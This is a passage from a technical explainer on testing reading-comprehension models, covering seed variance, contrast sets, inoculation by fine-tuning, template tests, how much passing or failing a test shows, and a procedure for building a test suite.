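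The last explanation is chance in training. A random seed determines details such as the order in which a model sees its training examples. Bartolo and colleagues trained the SQuAD-only RoBERTa with six seeds, and its failure rate on the before/after test averaged 67.2%, with a standard deviation of 31.7 points. Very different sets of results would fit those two figures:

| Six possible failure rates | Average | Standard deviation |
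|---|---|---|
| five at 80%, one at 3% | 67% | 31 |
| three at 96%, three at 38% | 67% | 32 |

In the first row, one model learned the skill almost perfectly, while the other five learned very little from the same data. In the second row, no model learned it well. The average is uncertain by about 33 points, so we can't say whether RoBERTa is better than the single BERT model, which had a failure rate of 82.9%.

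Training on AdversarialQA brought the average down to 0.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so all six models must have been close to zero. That improvement is far too large and consistent to be luck. A tester who trained only one model of each kind could still have missed it if the SQuAD-only model happened to be good. Whatever the test items, only repeated training can rule out chance differences between training runs.

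### Contrast sets

Contrast sets address the problem of unfamiliar text by starting from the dataset's own test items. An expert takes one item, called the pivot, and makes small edits that usually change the right answer. Gardner and colleagues picture the correct answers as regions on a map. An ordinary test set samples points across the map but may leave areas empty, whereas a contrast set samples several points close together on both sides of a border.

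"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" recommends that a dataset's designers write the edits, because they know which abilities it is supposed to test. They don't look at a model's answers while editing, so their items, unlike AddSent's, don't depend on one model's quirks.

Quoref, one of the ten datasets they edited, tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun or similar expression refers to. One passage says that the secret agent Matt Helm must stop the sinister Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". The edited version inserts "even though he is" before "armed", which changes the natural answer to "Who is armed?" from Helm to Tung-Tze.

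Gardner and colleagues report the average score on the edited items and also a consistency score:

consistency = sets in which every answer is right / all sets

The original item counts as part of its set. A span answer counts as right only if its F1 is above 0.8, which is strict for short answers. If the reference is "Anna Berg" and the model adds one word to it, the F1 is exactly 0.8 and the whole set fails.

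| Dataset | Model | F1, original items | F1, edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref | span model built on XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
| DROP | model built on BERT-large | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |

A consistency of 30% is lower than an F1 of 55 partly because consistency requires the model to get every item in a set right. A model that got each item right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would get all three items in a set right only 22% of the time (0.6³). Consistency also counts sets in which the model failed the original, whereas the DICE score for the football reports excludes them. Low consistency can therefore mean that the model is weak at the task in general.

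The human scores help separate the effect of harder questions from that of model faults. On Quoref, the human score fell from 95.2 F1 on the original items to 88.4 on the edited ones. If the edits made the questions harder for the model by the same amount, the added difficulty would explain 6.8 points of its 15.1-point fall and leave 8.3 unexplained. This estimate is rough because the sample was small (at least 100 questions) and the people tested were members of the research team, though not the ones who had written the edits.

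The weakness with reversed comparatives also appears in DROP, where the questions are about real passages rather than built from templates. Some of the edits to its questions change "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier". In a sample of 100 edited items, the model scored 53.2 F1 on those that reversed part of the meaning and 47.3 on those that changed the order of events, compared with 67.5 on those that added a step of reasoning. Each figure is based on fewer than 40 items.

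Writing edits by hand takes time, though less than building a dataset. Four people needed about 35 hours to write 700 items for Quoref, or three minutes each. The 947 items for DROP took about 16 hours. But this method leaves few examples of any one phenomenon, and a tester interested in "slightly" and "extremely" might find hardly any passages to edit.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Even after a tester has ruled out the rival explanations and concluded that the model lacks the skill, the model may never have needed the skill in training, or it may be unable to learn it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They continue training the model on a small number of examples from the difficult test, then measure it again on held-out examples from both the original test and the difficult one.

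| Result | Original test | Difficult test | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | stays high | rises to nearly the same level | the original training data lacked variety |
| Nothing changes | stays high | stays low | the model cannot easily learn the skill |
| The original score falls | falls | may rise | the difficult examples conflict with the original data or contain patterns of their own |

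All three results appeared in tests of natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the empty phrase "and true is true" to a sentence badly misled the models, but training one of them on 100 examples closed over 90% of the performance gap. That fault reflected something missing from the original training data. Misspelled words remained difficult after the extra training, even for a version of the model that read words letter by letter.

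On a test of numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples closed the whole gap for one model, but its score on the original test fell substantially. The model probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer more than 80% of the items. For instance, 35% of the items contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label.

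Training on 400 examples with AddSent-style distractors closed more than 60% of BiDAF's gap but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD by 7%. QANet, another span model of the period, behaved similarly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models used the distractor's position, which is always last. That fits Jia and Liang's results after they moved the distractor.

The loss on SQuAD may have a simpler cause. Liu and colleagues continued training on difficult examples alone, and a model can forget some of its earlier task when the new training data leaves that task out. When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on original and distractor passages together, it lost only 0.7 points. A tester could check this explanation by mixing ordinary examples into the small set of difficult ones. If the loss disappears, the two kinds of data do not conflict.

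#### A closer look at the remedy

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, repeated the experiment with ELECTRA-small and AddOneSent. They chose the examples in three ways: at random, only from passages with a distractor, or by a method called dataset cartography. For the last, they trained a model for five rounds on the distractor data and selected the examples on which its F1 varied most. They also shuffled the sentences of each test passage, so that the distractor could be anywhere:

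| F1 | SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddOneSent, shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before inoculation | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 examples with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 examples chosen by cartography | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

Cartography reduced the gap between the SQuAD and AddOneSent scores (the first two columns) from 15.3 points to 0.2. The AddOneSent score rose by 12.4 points, but the SQuAD score also fell by 2.7, so interpreting the smaller gap requires both scores.

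Chen and Tanrikulu argue that the improvement does not depend on the distractor's position. Their shuffled test only partly supports this, because all three models gained about half as much on it as on the usual format. Shuffling also separates pronouns from the names they refer to, but the test before inoculation suggests this lowers scores by only about two points.

The gains may also be overstated, because the study seems to test on all 1,787 passages, including the 500 or 700 used for inoculation, and describes no separate test set. Only 728 of the passages contain a distractor. Before inoculation, the model's exact match was 45% on those and 75% on the rest, so the combined score of about 63% greatly understates the damage.

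The same trade-off occurs outside span models. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tested RoBERTa-large on judging whether statements follow from a table. After the model was further fine-tuned on 100 to 300 altered examples, its accuracy rose on altered examples of the same kind and fell on the original tests.

BERT-base succeeded on words such as "almost" after training on football reports, which rules out the second outcome in the table for these words, at least in that kind of text.

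### What template tests are good for

Templates are useful because they isolate one skill, whereas a real paragraph would almost always give the model some clue besides the comparative. They also take very little work to produce and can supply hundreds of cases for words that seldom determine the answer in existing datasets.

Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier survey that criticises specially built test sets for being small and unlike real data. Templates solve the problem of size but make the examples even less realistic. To address this, CheckList combines templates with edits to real text, but its edits to SQuAD cover typos, names and irrelevant sentences, and none of them reverses a comparative.

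Even a perfectly fair template test says little about how often users will meet the fault. That depends on how often their questions require the skill. Here is an estimate with BERT-large's published failure rates and invented frequencies:

| Fault | Share of users' questions affected | Failure rate | Share of all answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative in the passage, its antonym in the question | 0.1% | 67.3% | 0.07% |
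| Typo in the question | 5% | 11.6% | 0.58% |

The typo has a much lower failure rate but would change about eight times as many answers. Some of the changed answers could still be correct, but a developer with these users should probably fix typos first. The order might be different if a wrong comparison could lead someone to take the larger of two doses.

Natural text does not solve this problem by itself. The 62% error rate in the 2022 contest came from questions about real passages, but Kovatchev and colleagues acknowledge that the team sometimes skipped passages that were too simple or offered no good distractor, and that it spent five to ten minutes on each passage. The figure therefore measures how often determined linguists can make the model fail. Measuring how often ordinary users get wrong answers requires a sample of the questions they ask.

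### Why passing proves less than failing

A model that fails a fair item requiring a skill does not have that skill reliably. A model that passes may have used the skill, or a shortcut that gives the same answer. A pass is therefore stronger evidence of the skill when fewer shortcuts lead to the right answer.

Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model reads comparatives properly or uses a certain shortcut. A proper reader would pass the test with a probability of 98%, and a model with the shortcut would pass with a probability of 80%. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is a proper reader after each result:

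| Result | Chance of proper reading |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% |
| The model passes | 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80) = 55% |
| The model fails | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20) = 9% |

The failure is informative, but the pass provides almost no evidence. If the tester adds a template on which the shortcut passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model isn't using the shortcut to 0.98 / 1.08, or 91%. A pass can therefore be good evidence, but only against shortcuts the tester has thought of.

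While preparing for the contest, Kovatchev and colleagues found that their model did surprisingly well on many of the linguistic tricks they tried, so they gave it questions that made no sense. When they asked about a Golden Globe for best actor in 1997 and supplied a passage about the nineteenth-century colonizer Stephen Austin, the model answered with Austin's name. When they asked a garbled question about Tweedledum and Tweedledee, it returned a phrase from the part of the passage that most resembled the question. Matching the answer type and matching words could also explain many of its correct answers to sensible questions.

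Schlegel and colleagues therefore describe handling their modifications as necessary but not sufficient for reading comprehension. Gardner and colleagues say the same of doing well on contrast sets, because nobody can write every possible edit of a passage, and they note that it also applies to ordinary test sets. A high SQuAD score likewise shows only that a model did well on a limited set of questions.

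### Building and reporting a test suite

The following procedure covers the main explanations with little extra work. The examples use the passage "Anna is taller than Tom".

1. Choose one skill and write down the shortcuts that could imitate it, such as always returning the first name. Add a template on which each shortcut fails.
2. Give each case a question that needs the skill ("Who is shorter?"), one that does not ("Who is taller?"), and a control with the same answer in easier words. Here the control is "Tom is shorter than Anna", again with "Who is shorter?".
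3. Ask at least two people who did not write the items to answer about 100 of them. Remove faulty patterns, check the word lists for duplicates such as "advisor" and "adviser", and report the human score.
4. Decide what counts as correct before running the model. Report exact answers and answers that name the right thing with different boundaries separately, and count abstentions on their own.
5. Train the model with several seeds and publish the result of each run. For a downloaded model, state that the result describes a single run.
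6. Report the failure rate for each template and each word pair, next to the rate that guessing would produce. Say how many questions a case contains and whether one wrong answer fails it.
7. If you retrain the model on such cases, keep all versions of a passage or template on the same side of the split between training and test data. Then test it on a new format and on ordinary questions.
8. Look for the skill in a sample of real users' questions, and report how often it decides the answer and how serious a mistake would be.
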